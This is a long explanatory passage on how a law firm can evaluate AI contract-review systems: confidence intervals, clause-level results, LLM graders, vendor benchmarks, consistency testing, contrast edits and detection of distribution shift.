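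*Resampling by whole contract* gives an interval that accounts for related answers. The firm draws at random from its 31 contracts 31 times, returning each contract after it is drawn. Some contracts come up more than once and others not at all, but each brings all 17 of its answers. The firm calculates the score for the resulting set, repeats the process 1,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. If several contracts share a template, it should draw whole templates. Resampling single answers would make the interval too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical language-model evaluations understate their standard errors by 40 to 60%, so the true intervals would be roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the reported ones.

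Resampling can't measure uncertainty when a system makes no errors, because every resample also has a perfect score. In Tekin's study, the model gave no false answers about governing law in the 19 contracts without a governing-law clause. The Wilson interval for that result still extends to a false-answer rate of 17%.

### What 102 contracts can show

Tekin's study, published in September 2026, shows that even a fairly large test set can leave few examples per clause when the results are split by clause. Tekin tested an existing version of RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned on CUAD, on CUAD's 102 test contracts. Each contract had 41 questions, for a total of 4,182, of which 2,938 had no answer in the contract.

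For each kind of clause, Tekin used 62 other contracts to set a separate cutoff on the model's passage scores, meant to recover 90% of the passages that CUAD's annotators had marked. The model couldn't reach 90% for 12 kinds of clause, so for those Tekin used the lowest cutoff available, which let through almost everything.

The model found 82.2% of the marked passages in the test contracts, but with a precision of only 8.2%. It returned at least one passage for 1,335 of the 2,938 no-answer questions, or 45.4%. Resampling by whole contract gave a 95% interval of 43.3% to 47.9%. These questions accounted for 64% of all the text strings the model returned, so a lawyer using it would spend much of their time checking passages for clauses that aren't in the contract.

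By the counts in Tekin's full results, 11 of the 41 kinds of clause account for 942 of the 1,335 false answers. The model answered almost every no-answer question about these 11, which include minimum commitments, changes of control and warranty duration. On the rest, it answered about 20% of no-answer questions, close to the rate implied by GPT-4.1's scores in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, although they used a different procedure. Tekin's fallback cutoff, which at least three of the 11 used, is therefore probably responsible for much of the overall rate of 45.4%.

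Only nine of the 41 kinds of clause had at least 30 test contracts with the clause and 30 without:

| Clause | Contracts with it | Contracts without it | No-answer questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 32 | 70 | 2.9% |
| Audit rights | 38 | 64 | 7.8% |
| Licence grant | 50 | 52 | 11.5% |
| Anti-assignment | 72 | 30 | 20.0% |
| Exclusivity | 33 | 69 | 27.5% |
| Revenue or profit sharing | 35 | 67 | 28.4% |
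| Cap on liability | 44 | 58 | 32.8% |
| Effective date | 70 | 32 | 75.0% |
| Minimum commitment | 32 | 70 | 100.0% |

The minimum of 30 is a convention. If Tekin had required 20 contracts of each kind, 18 clauses would have qualified, and with 40 only two would have. Every test contract names its parties, so this set cannot measure how often the model invents parties. Only one contract has a source-code escrow clause, which arranges for a third party to hold a supplier's code. The model gave no answers about escrow, so it gave no false ones but missed all five relevant passages.

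Tekin's intervals also provide a rough check on the assumed correlation of 0.1. The interval for false answers implies a within-contract correlation of about 0.02 by the formula above, and the interval for recall implies about 0.17. At 0.17, the firm's test would need 44 contracts per type instead of 31. These figures are approximate because the contracts have different numbers of marked passages.

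The study covers one checkpoint (a saved version of a trained model) and one rule for setting cutoffs, so its 45.4% is no guide to how often a current language model answers no-answer questions. Tekin may also have set the cutoffs on contracts that the model had seen in training, had access to the test file before the final run, and corrected the scoring after seeing the results. No lawyer checked whether passages counted as false answers were relevant. The shortage of examples is a more general finding, because any system tested on the same 102 contracts would have only one chance to find an escrow clause.

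### Grading by another model

If the answers are yes or no, a firm can compare them with the lawyers' labels automatically. Free-text answers, such as a summary of the payment terms, need someone to read and grade them. Many developers use a second language model, the *grader*, for this.

*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, by researchers at the legal technology company Robin AI and at Amazon Web Services, describes a grader for contract answers. Its designers asked four lawyers how they check a colleague's work, and found that they usually check one assertion at a time. The grader therefore splits each answer into separate assertions and labels them correct, incorrect or irrelevant. It also lists important points that the answer left out. One score is

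correctness = correct assertions / (correct + incorrect assertions)

and the others are precision, which falls with each irrelevant assertion, and recall, which falls with each omission.

Splitting answers into separate assertions also helped human graders agree on correctness. On 150 answers about contracts from LegalBench, two lawyers agreed 77% of the time when grading whole answers and 88% when grading separate assertions. Their agreement on relevance barely changed (53% and 54%).

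The automatic grader's results were weaker. On the company's private data, the grader's correctness scores matched the lawyers' for 95% of answers after rounding. But more than 90% of answers were typically correct, so a grader that approved everything would have done almost as well. The correlation between the grader's scores and the lawyers' was 0.26. It was 0.70 on the LegalBench answers, perhaps partly because the researchers had added 20 answers with deliberate errors. In a review of 212 grading errors, the most common fault was leniency about missing detail (90 cases). A smaller, fine-tuned grader agreed with the human labels about 82% of the time but labelled no assertion incorrect, although the lawyers had found 24 that were.

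The private data cover nine document types, with only five contracts each. This weakens the experiment suggested earlier, which would use these data to measure transfer between types, because a hundred questions about five leases are much less informative than a hundred questions about a hundred leases. The LegalBench results by type rest on even fewer contracts per type, since the researchers used 12 contracts and listed 12 types. Splitting the answers raised the lawyers' agreement on correctness from 64% to 91% for the strategic alliance agreement and lowered it from 100% to 82% for the distributor agreement. With so few contracts, we can't attribute either change to the document type. These figures also measure agreement between lawyers, so they can't show whether the automatic grader works better on some types than others.

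A grader can fail on a new document type for the same reasons as the system it grades. *BenGER* (2026), a set of German legal problems, provides an example from outside contracts. When GPT-5.4-mini graded answers written by people, it passed a statistical test for replacing a human reviewer, but it failed the same test on answers written by models. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded models' attempts at a written exam for Poland's public procurement appeal board. It had the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis, but still gave higher marks than the official committee and overlooked many of the legal weaknesses the committee found.

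Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for correcting a grader's score. Let *s* be the share of answers that the grader accepts, *a* the share of correct answers that it accepts, and *r* the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Then

true accuracy = (s + r − 1) / (a + r − 1)

Correcting an automated grader's scores to match human judgments can change them considerably. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a grader with people on questions about statutes. The people accepted 72.0% of the answers and the grader accepted 62.1%, mostly because the grader rejected correct answers as too vague.

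Lee and colleagues show that their corrected score remains unbiased under a shift between the answers used to check the grader and the answers it later grades. This holds if the grader's own error rates, *a* and *r*, stay the same. A new document type can change them, as in this invented example:

| | NDAs | Employment contracts |
|---|---|---|
| System's true accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Correct answers the grader accepts | 95% | 95% |
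| Wrong answers the grader rejects | 80% | 50% |
| Grader's uncorrected score | 87.5% | 86% |
| Score corrected with the NDA error rates | 90% | 88% |

The grader doesn't detect that some employment clauses are void, so it approves half of the wrong answers. The system's accuracy has fallen by ten points, but the firm measures a fall of only two. The formula would have given the correct accuracy, 80%, if the firm had used the grader's error rates on employment contracts.

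The firm therefore has to check its grader against lawyers on answers about employment contracts. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) describes such a check for legal research. Three attorneys and three candidate graders scored the same 341 items from 45 answers. An individual attorney agreed with the majority of attorneys 83.4% of the time, and all three models matched or exceeded the attorneys' kappa. The researchers chose GPT-5.4 because its pass rate was closest to the attorneys' and its errors were fairly balanced, with 5.6% false positives and 7.0% false negatives.

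Such a check also needs enough wrong answers to estimate how many the grader catches. In one example from Lee and colleagues, where the grader accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones, getting an interval narrower than ten points takes about 200 human-labelled answers. A single correction for all questions can mislead if the grader is good on notice periods but poor on enforceability. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes estimating error rates separately for different groups of answers.

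The firm should keep using the same version of the grader, too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested 12 models as graders of school essays, and every version change it examined made grading stricter or more lenient, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. If the firm graded its NDA answers with one version and its employment answers with a newer one, part of the measured source drop could come from the change of grader.

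### Reading vendors' benchmarks

A published comparison may not adequately replace a test built for the new document type. Wardas (2026), in *LLMs for Clause Rectification in German Employment Contracts*, advises against choosing a legal AI system from general rankings, because results on particular subtasks can differ widely. Comparisons of contract review systems are more relevant, but the companies that publish them often sell one of the products tested.

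LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark* (2026) ranked the company's own product first on all 21 guidelines. In each of 3,282 comparisons, a language model chose the better of two reviews of the same contract, one by LegalOn's product and one by a general model such as Claude Opus 4.6. The grader wasn't told which system had written which review. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed, and LegalOn counted a win only if the grader chose the same review both times, which is a sensible precaution against a grader that favours whichever review comes first.

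The comparison is also uneven because the general models received the whole contract and all the guidelines at once, while LegalOn's product checked each guideline separately. LegalOn says most in-house teams use general models this way, so the result may be realistic for them. But a firm could send a general model one guideline at a time, and the benchmark doesn't show how much of LegalOn's lead would then remain.

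The results also measure preference, not accuracy. For a guideline requiring NDAs to define the purpose of sharing information, the grader preferred LegalOn's review to the best general model's in 74% of comparisons. That percentage excludes ties, and in any comparison both reviews may have been right or both wrong. If LegalOn spread its 3,282 comparisons evenly over the guidelines and rival models, each combination of guideline and model had only about 15. Winning 11 of 15 would be 73%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 89%. For one guideline on master services agreements, LegalOn's reported preference rate of 61%, or about 1.6 wins per loss, is also hard to reconcile with its reported win-to-loss ratio of 1.9.

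LegalOn's chief executive wrote in a sponsored article that "no benchmark can replace a buyer testing a system on its own contracts" (Lewis, in *What Legal AI Benchmarks Reveal That Model Names Don’t*). This is particularly true for a firm changing document types. The guidelines in LegalOn's examples differ between leases, NDAs and clinical trial agreements, so a buyer couldn't use those examples to separate the effect of a new document type from the effect of a harder question.

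In Ivo's *Contract Review Comparison*, three attorneys scored edits to 19 contracts without knowing who had made them. An experienced lawyer averaged 4.56 out of 10, Ivo's product 4.52 and Claude for Word 3.50. Ivo's press release (2026) described the study as an "independent, third-party benchmark", but according to its own report, Ivo conducted the study. The report gives the number of judges as three in most places and five in another.

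Ivo acknowledges several limitations. It tested only one human lawyer and one prompt for Claude, and it built the playbook into its own product's configuration but gave it to Claude in the prompt. The overall score also mixes legal judgment with skills such as preserving a document's formatting. A difference of 0.04 between Ivo and one lawyer doesn't establish that they are equally good. To establish that, Ivo would have had to decide in advance how small a difference counts as equal, then show that the interval around the difference lay within that margin.

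The 19 contracts came from six document types, including NDAs and master services agreements, an average of about three per type. If each review had been graded pass or fail, even three passes out of three would have given an interval of 44% to 100% for the pass rate. The study therefore can't show how well Ivo, Claude or the lawyer handles any one type.

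## Checking consistency across closely related questions and documents

In the tests described so far, the firm asks the system each question once, in one form. Lawyers who use the system will word the same question in different ways, and will ask it alone or in a list of twenty. They will also ask it about contracts in which the relevant clause differs only in names and numbering. The system may answer correctly in one of these cases and incorrectly in another, so the firm needs to know how often a correct answer stays correct across these variations.

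### Measures of consistency

Suppose the firm has *N* items, each a question about a contract with a known answer. It puts each item to the system in *K* variations that leave the correct answer unchanged. Let *c(i, v)* be 1 if the system is right on item *i* in variation *v*, and 0 if it is wrong. Then

mean accuracy = (1 / NK) × Σᵢ Σᵥ c(i, v)

*Consistent correctness* is the share of items that the system gets right in every variation:

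consistent correctness = (1 / N) × Σᵢ [ c(i, 1) × c(i, 2) × … × c(i, K) ]

*Answer consistency* is the share of items to which the system gives the same answer in every variation, right or wrong:

answer consistency = consistent correctness + share of items with the same wrong answer every time

Mean accuracy is a poor guide to consistent correctness, the share of items a system answers correctly in every variation. If a system has a mean accuracy of 90% on 100 items in ten variations, 100 of its 1,000 answers are wrong. If all the errors fall on the same ten items, consistent correctness is 90%. If each item has exactly one wrong answer, it is 0%. If errors occur independently, it is about 35% (0.9¹⁰). Adding variations can lower consistent correctness but never raise it (20 independent ones would give about 12%), so a firm should compare two systems only on the same set of variations.

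Answer consistency is easier to measure than accuracy because it doesn't require knowing the right answers. But a system that answers "not mentioned" to every question is 100% consistent.

A good average can also hide one document type that the system handles badly. *Worst-type accuracy* is the lowest accuracy across the types tested. If *A(t)* is the accuracy on type *t*,

worst-type accuracy = minimum of A(t) over all types t

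Suppose a system is 94% accurate on NDAs, 90% on master services agreements and 76% on employment contracts. If these make up 80%, 15% and 5% of a firm's work, the system's average accuracy is 92.5%, but its accuracy on the worst type is 76%. Small samples make the worst type look worse than it is, because the lowest of several scores is often low partly by chance. If the system's true accuracy were 80% on each of six types, and the firm scored 30 independent answers per type, the lowest of the six scores would average about 71%.

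### Ten models and four ways of asking

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured consistent correctness on ContractNLI for ten models. They first gave each model all 123 test contracts and asked for its answers to all 17 statements about a contract in one request. They then chose 30 of the contracts at random, with one statement for each, and asked about that statement in four ways:

- The model sees only that statement.
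- The model sees all 17 statements but answers only the chosen one.
- The model sees and answers all 17, with the chosen one first.
- The model sees and answers all 17, with the chosen one last.

They sent each request three times, so each model received each of the 30 questions 12 times. The contract, the statement and the correct answer stayed the same throughout.

| Model | Accuracy, 123 contracts | Mean accuracy, 30 questions | Always right | Same wrong answer every time | Answer varied | No usable answer at least once |
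|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.4% | 86.7% | 24 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Jev | 77.4% | 79.4% | 23 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.2% | 85.3% | 22 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.0% | 81.9% | 22 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.8% | 76.4% | 22 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.5% | 82.5% | 21 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82.6% | 80.6% | 20 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.4% | 81.9% | 19 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
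| Qwen-3.5 9B | 79.1% | 79.2% | 18 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen-3.5 4B | 74.2% | 77.5% | 17 | 2 | 8 | 3 |

The best model, Claude Sonnet 5, answered 24 of the 30 questions (80%) correctly all 12 times, so all its errors were on the other six. Its mean accuracy was 86.7%. If its errors had been independent, it would have been right all 12 times on only about five questions.

Models with similar average accuracy distributed their errors differently across questions. Jev got 286 of its 360 answers right and Qwen-3.5 9B got 285, but Jev was always right on 23 questions and Qwen on 18. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both always right on 22 questions, although their mean accuracies were nine points apart. Astra gave the same wrong answer 12 times to each of six questions, while most of Gemini's failures were intermittent.

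The models also made different kinds of errors, which average accuracy doesn't show. Across all 123 contracts, Sonnet was five points more accurate than Jev, but it recognised only 55% of the contradicted statements, compared with 77% for Jev. Sonnet made up for this on statements that the contract doesn't mention (80% against 67%). A lawyer looking for terms that conflict with the client's requirements might reasonably prefer Jev.

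### Changes that the total conceals

Changing how questions are asked can correct *f* wrong answers, make *r* right answers wrong and replace *w* wrong answers with different wrong ones. The number of right answers then changes by *f* − *r*, although *f* + *r* + *w* answers have changed. When Zhang and colleagues showed Qwen-3.5 4B all 17 statements instead of one, it got 68 of 90 answers right both times, but nine answers changed. Four wrong answers became right, four right answers became wrong, and one wrong answer changed to another wrong answer.

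One of those changes involved an NDA that excluded information lawfully obtained from a third party. The model's answer changed from "not mentioned" to the correct finding that the recipient may acquire similar information elsewhere. Another involved an NDA in which the parties promised not to use confidential information without consent. The model's answer on whether the contract limits how the recipient may use the information changed from correct to incorrect.

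The researchers compared each way of asking with the next in the list, making three comparisons for each of the ten models. In 22 of the 30 comparisons, some answers improved while others got worse. The best way of asking also varied by model. Haiku's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 76.7% when the chosen statement came last instead of first, while Sonnet's rose by one percentage point. A firm therefore can't assume that advice on arranging questions for one model will work for another.

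In a larger experiment on 30 other contracts, with 510 answers per model, the researchers asked GPT-5.6 Luna about the statements one at a time instead of all together. 68 answers changed, but the number of right answers rose by only one because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Luna recognised 41 of the 48 contradicted statements, up from 34, and 124 of the 182 unmentioned ones, up from 106, but only 237 of the 280 supported ones, down from 261.

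Some of these answers would have changed anyway, because a language model can answer the same request differently the second time. Luna changed 14 of its 510 answers when the researchers repeated the request. GPT-5.6 Terra changed 33 on an identical repeat and 37 when the statements were reordered, so the new order may have made little difference. The two Qwen models changed no answers on an identical repeat with deliberate randomness turned off, but changed 83 and 51 when the statements were reordered. A firm should therefore repeat the original request a few times before attributing a changed answer to a variation.

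### Repeating the question and taking a vote

Variation between identical requests raises a doubt about the 30-question results, since a model that answers 12 times might slip at least once however the question is put. Zhang and colleagues tested this with four of the models. They sent one request 12 times, then compared the results with 12 new answers spread over the four ways of asking:

| Model | Always right, identical requests | Always right, varied requests | Same answer, identical requests | Same answer, varied requests |
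|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25 | 23 | 30 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24 | 22 | 29 | 23 |
| Jev | 24 | 23 | 29 | 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 | 20 | 24 | 22 |

When the requests varied, each model had one or two fewer questions that it always answered correctly, but each of these differences could be due to chance. The clearest effect was that Sonnet's answer consistency fell by 20 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 37). Sonnet gave the same wrong answer 12 times to each of five questions when the requests were identical, but to only one question when they varied. A firm that checked for unreliable answers by repeating the same request would have found almost no sign of trouble on those five questions, whereas rewording the request might have produced some disagreement.

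The researchers then put the varied requests to the same four models for the other 93 test contracts, again with one question each:

| Model | Same answer every time | Of those, right | Always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 84 of 93 | 79.8% | 67 of 93 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77 of 93 | 85.7% | 66 of 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76 of 93 | 92.1% | 70 of 93 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72 of 93 | 88.9% | 64 of 93 |

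Jev was the most consistent, but its consistent answers were the least often correct. Thirteen of its 17 repeated errors concerned statements that the contract didn't address. For example, one NDA allowed the recipient to use the information only as the agreement set out. Jev had to judge the statement that the agreement grants the recipient no right to the information. ContractNLI labels this statement as not addressed by the contract, but Jev answered "contradicted" all 12 times.

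Repeated errors also limit what a firm can gain by asking several times and taking the majority answer. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of answering a particular question correctly, independently on each attempt. The probability that at least two of three attempts are right is

3p² − 2p³

Voting raises the chance of a right answer to 90% if *p* is 80%, but lowers it to 22% if *p* is 30%. If the model is always wrong, voting changes nothing. Voting therefore helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong.

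In Zhang and colleagues' data, the two effects nearly cancelled out. On the 30 questions, voting over three identical requests changed accuracy by −0.4 to +0.4 percentage points, depending on the model, and voting over three varied requests raised it by 0.2 to 1.1 points. On the other 93 questions, voting lowered accuracy by up to one point for three of the four models and raised it by 0.4 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of these changes was clearly different from zero, and votes of five did no better. A vote of three costs three times as much as one answer. Voting cannot correct an answer that a model gets wrong in the same way every time, and questions with such answers accounted for 74% of Jev's errors on the 93 contracts and 42% of Sonnet's.

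More computation within a single answer had a similar effect. With step-by-step reasoning switched on and some other settings changed, the two Qwen models wrote more than 60 times as much text, and their mean accuracy on 30 development questions rose by four and eight points. The number of questions the 4B model always answered correctly stayed at 17, while the number for the 9B model rose from 16 to 18.

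Thirty questions are too few to rank the models. The 95% interval for Sonnet's rate of consistently correct answers runs from 63% to 93%, and it led Jev by only one question. When the researchers repeated the requests about a week later, Sonnet fell from 24 to 22 and Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 21 to 23. On the 93 further contracts, Sonnet led Jev by three questions, which could also be chance. The researchers counted nine service failures as wrong answers, which slightly lowered the scores of the other three models.

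The study also relied on ContractNLI's existing labels, and no lawyer reviewed the disputed answers. In the NDA where Qwen lost a correct answer, the quoted sentence bans all use without consent. According to the label, this supports the statement that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement. Another lawyer might answer "not mentioned" based on that sentence alone. Some of the errors that models repeated 12 times may therefore be defensible readings. Every contract was an NDA, so the study can't measure accuracy on the contract type where a model does worst, or show whether consistency falls when a system moves to employment contracts.

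### Varying the contract

Zhang and colleagues changed the request but not the contracts. A firm moving to a new document type should also vary the contracts, making some edits that leave the correct answer unchanged and others that reverse it.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software that borrows from ordinary software testing. In CheckList, an *invariance test* changes the input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer, while a *directional expectation test* changes it so that the answer should change in a known way. Because each test compares two answers from the same system, it can also be run on unlabelled documents. According to Racharak (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, CheckList exposed weaknesses in how commercial language models handled negation.

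*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposes a related method in which experts slightly edit items from an existing test set so that the correct answer changes. The paper recommends that the people who created the test set also write the edits, because they know what each item is meant to test. In a law firm, these would be the lawyers who labelled the contracts.

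Here is an imaginary clause from an NDA between two companies:

> **7.2** Northgate may not disclose Confidential Information to any third party without Harlow's prior written consent.

The statement to check is that Northgate needs Harlow's written consent before it discloses Confidential Information to its outside auditor. The contract supports it. The first three edits below should leave that answer alone, and the last three should reverse it:

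| Edit | Text after the edit | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| New names and numbering | "**12.4** Alder may not disclose Confidential Information to any third party without Birch's prior written consent." | Supported |
| Paraphrase | "Northgate may disclose Confidential Information to a third party only if Harlow has first consented in writing." | Supported |
| Another document type | The original clause, under the heading "General" in a master services agreement | Supported |
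| Deleted "not" | "Northgate may disclose Confidential Information to any third party without Harlow's prior written consent." | Contradicted |
| Added exception | The original clause, followed by "except that Northgate may disclose it to its outside auditor without consent" | Contradicted |
| Conflicting schedule | The original clause, with a schedule that says: "Northgate's outside auditor may receive Confidential Information without Harlow's consent. This Schedule prevails over clause 7.2." | Contradicted |

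Each edit can change more than the tester intended. New party names have to appear throughout the contract and in the question, and cross-references have to match the new numbering. If a clause is moved to a master services agreement, its definitions have to move too, and nothing in the new document may override it. The question also has to be about what the text provides rather than whether it complies with a playbook, because compliance can change with the document type.

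The schedule needs its second sentence, which sets out which text prevails. Without that rule, a lawyer might say that the contract is contradictory, and the system should report the conflict instead of choosing between the texts. Deleting the "not" produces a term so unusual that a human reader would suspect a typing error. This makes it a good test of whether a model reads the text or relies on the usual wording of such clauses, but the firm should tell the system to report the contract's terms as written.

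To catch accidental changes, a second lawyer should answer the question for each edited contract without knowing which answer the first lawyer intended. If they disagree, the firm should rewrite or drop the edit. The edits should also change the answer in different ways. If every edit turned "supported" into "contradicted", the test could miss a system that reports contradictions too often. Restoring a missing "not" turns "contradicted" into "supported", and deleting the whole clause should change the answer to "not mentioned".

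The firm should report results separately for the three edits that should leave the answer unchanged and the three that should change it. A system that recognises the topic of clause 7.2 and always answers "supported" would be right on four of the seven versions (the original and six edits), or 57%. Its consistent correctness would be 100% on the original and the first three edits, but 0% once the last three are included. Answer consistency is useful only for edits that should leave the answer unchanged, because giving the same answer after the other edits is a mistake.

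Moving a clause to another document type tests for distribution shift more directly than comparing scores on two sets of contracts, because the clause and the question stay the same. Suppose a firm tests 60 clauses, each from a different NDA, in their original contracts and then in master services agreements. The system answers 9 correctly only in the NDA and 2 correctly only in the services agreement. Eleven answers have therefore changed between correct and incorrect, and accuracy has fallen by 7 answers out of 60, or about 12 percentage points. If the surrounding document made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 2 would occur about 6.5% of the time, so the firm would want to test more clauses before drawing a conclusion. The test also keeps the NDA wording, which may differ from the wording in services agreements, so it can't replace a test on unmodified services agreements.

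When the firm calculates a confidence interval, it should resample whole contracts, with all their edited versions. Passing every edit is weaker evidence than failing one, because the model may still fail on edits that nobody thought to write. For this reason, the contrast-sets paper describes expert-written edits as giving only an upper bound on how well a model follows the correct rule.

### Flaws written by a language model

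Language models can produce more edits than lawyers can write by hand. *Better Call CLAUSE* used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, to insert ten types of flaw into contracts. These types covered five kinds of defect (ambiguity, omission, inconsistent terminology, faulty structure and direct inconsistency), each of which could conflict with either another part of the contract or the law. Gemini 2.5 Flash then discarded the flaws it rated too weak, leaving 7,514 altered contracts containing 23,955 flaws. Since CUAD and ContractNLI hold only 1,117 contracts between them, many of the altered contracts must be versions of the same original.

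The researchers then asked four models whether a contract contained any discrepancy. They report that Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with an F1 of 63% to 65% on the CUAD contracts. Its recall was 90% to 96%, but its precision was only about 48% to 50%. Those scores imply that about half the contracts in the test had no inserted flaw, and that the model reported a discrepancy in about 95% of those contracts. A system that always answered "yes" would have had a slightly higher F1, about 66%.

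Gemini's F1 was 41% to 52% on the NDAs in ContractNLI, lower than on the CUAD contracts, and the researchers describe ContractNLI as the harder dataset. But Gemini's scores imply that only about 30% of the NDAs had an inserted flaw, compared with half of the CUAD contracts. The lower base rate alone would reduce precision, so the lower F1 doesn't show that NDAs are harder.

When asked to name the law that a flawed clause broke, models scored under 14% at best. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the models' explanations on a five-point scale, typically giving them about 4 for clarity and about 2 for completeness. The four models tested (the two Gemini models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B) are well behind those in the ContractNLI experiment above, so these results are a poor guide to current systems.

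The results are also hard to interpret because the researchers treated the original contracts as free of discrepancies when they produced the flaws. Long commercial contracts often contain vague or inconsistent terms, so some of Gemini's alarms that were counted as false may have been correct.

Some inserted flaws may not be flaws. The instructions for writing them included an example in which one section makes the vendor responsible for product warranties and another has the manufacturer process warranty claims. These are consistent if the vendor pays and the manufacturer handles the paperwork. A legal expert approved the types of flaw, but three language processing researchers, not lawyers, checked the sample of individual flaws. They accepted 98.6% of the sample, with an inter-rater agreement (kappa) of about 0.98. Agreement that high suggests that the flaws were easy to recognise using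 the researchers' guidelines, but it is weak evidence that a lawyer would object to them. The paper describes the sample as 25% of the dataset and also as 13,275 flaws, which would be 55%.

Using one family of models at every stage creates a further problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash filtered the flaws, took the test and helped to grade the explanations. A flaw that it couldn't recognise would probably not have survived the filter, so the test may favour Gemini models and leave out the subtle errors that a firm most needs to catch. Machine-written flaws may also share a style. Several example flaws in the instructions replace a strict duty with phrases such as "as deemed appropriate" or "make reasonable efforts". A model could learn to flag those phrases without working out how they change the contract.

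A firm can reduce these risks by having one model draft the edits, testing a different one, and asking a lawyer to approve each edit. It should also have the drafting model make an equal number of harmless edits, such as paraphrases. If the tested model flags the harmless edits as often as the flaws, it is probably reacting to the style of the new text.

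## Estimating performance on unlabelled documents and watching for change

Once a system is in use, new contracts arrive without correct answers attached. The firm then has two questions about them: has the text changed since it approved the system, and has accuracy fallen? Either can happen without the other:

| | Accuracy is the same | Accuracy has fallen |
|---|---|---|
| Text is the same | An ordinary month | The client cuts its playbook limit on confidentiality from five years to three, and the system applies the old limit |
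| Text has changed | The contracts have a new letterhead | The confidentiality duty now sits under "Conduct", and the system misses it |

The firm can answer the first question from the documents alone, but the second requires either some correct answers or an assumption in their place.

### Has the text changed?

A *two-sample classifier* is a small model trained to identify which of two collections a document came from. Suppose the firm takes 300 contracts from the test that justified deployment and 300 recent ones. It trains the classifier on 200 from each collection, then tests it on the remaining 200 contracts, 100 from each. If the collections are alike, the classifier will do no better than chance, and in about 95% of cases it will label between 86 and 114 correctly. If it labels 130 correctly, the text has almost certainly changed.

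The score doesn't show whether the change matters, because a new footer alone could let the classifier sort every contract correctly. The firm should read the contracts that the classifier was most certain were new. If they share only a footer, the engineer can delete it and retrain the classifier. If they share a new heading or clause, it belongs on the list of differences between document types. The method would miss a new playbook, because it assumes that any change that matters is visible in the text. It also assumes that the firm sampled both collections in the same way.

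Distance measures give a number for how far apart two collections are. *MAUVE*, which researchers designed to compare machine-written text with human writing, first turns each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. It sorts the embeddings into groups and compares the share of each collection in each group. If *P* and *Q* are the two sets of shares, it measures how far each is from the mixtures

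R = λP + (1 − λ)Q

for values of λ between 0 and 1, and summarises the results as an area. A score near 1 means that the collections are spread over the groups in much the same way, and a score near 0 means that they hardly overlap.

*Perplexity* measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *n* words, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(word | the words before it) )

If a model gives every word in a text a probability of 1/20, its perplexity on that text is 20. A firm could fine-tune a small model on its old contracts and see whether perplexity rises on new ones.

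MAUVE is useful only if the embeddings capture the differences that matter, and perplexity only if important changes make the text harder to predict. Both can miss the deletion of "not" from a confidentiality clause, because the embedding of the whole contract will hardly change and one surprising word has little effect on an average over 10,000 words. Measuring clauses separately makes such a change easier to detect.

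### Text distance and performance in LENS

A larger distance doesn't necessarily mean a larger loss of performance. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) examined the connection in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using a framework called LENS. They used English prompts that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024, so the results are about chatbot requests, not contracts.

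The study constructed 192 shifts, in which the new prompts came from a later period, a different group of users or a different place. It fine-tuned three open models on each of 27 sets of old prompts, producing 81 models. For each shift, GPT-4o compared responses to 100 new prompts from the model trained on old prompts with those from a model whose training data included prompts from the new period, group or place.

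| Shift | MAUVE | Comparisons lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| None (random samples) | 0.96 | – | – | – |

Seegmiller and Preum report an average "loss" of 73%, which is the share of head-to-head comparisons that the older model lost. This doesn't mean that quality fell by 73%, since a model whose responses were all slightly worse could lose every comparison. The figure is closer to a target drop than to a source drop, because both models answered the same new prompts.

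Shifts between user groups had slightly smaller text distances than shifts over time, but about twice the loss rate. A firm that used MAUVE to decide which shift to worry about would have chosen the wrong one. However, Seegmiller and Preum built the comparison models differently for the two kinds of shift. For time, they trained the comparison model on a sample from every period up to and including the new one. If the older model had data from periods 0 to 3 and the new prompts came from period 7, about half of the comparison model's data came from the same four periods and only an eighth from period 7. For user groups, they trained the comparison model entirely on the new group and the older model entirely on another. The two models therefore had less in common, which probably explains some of the difference in loss rates.

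Distance was a better guide within each kind of shift. Both distance and the loss rate grew as the training data became older. Prompts from Tokyo and California were unusually similar, with a MAUVE of 0.54, and models trained on the Tokyo prompts lost 77% of comparisons on the California ones, compared with 88% across all pairs of places. Perplexity was less useful. It was slightly lower for prompts from a new user group than for random samples, perhaps because the models had already seen so much varied text in pretraining.

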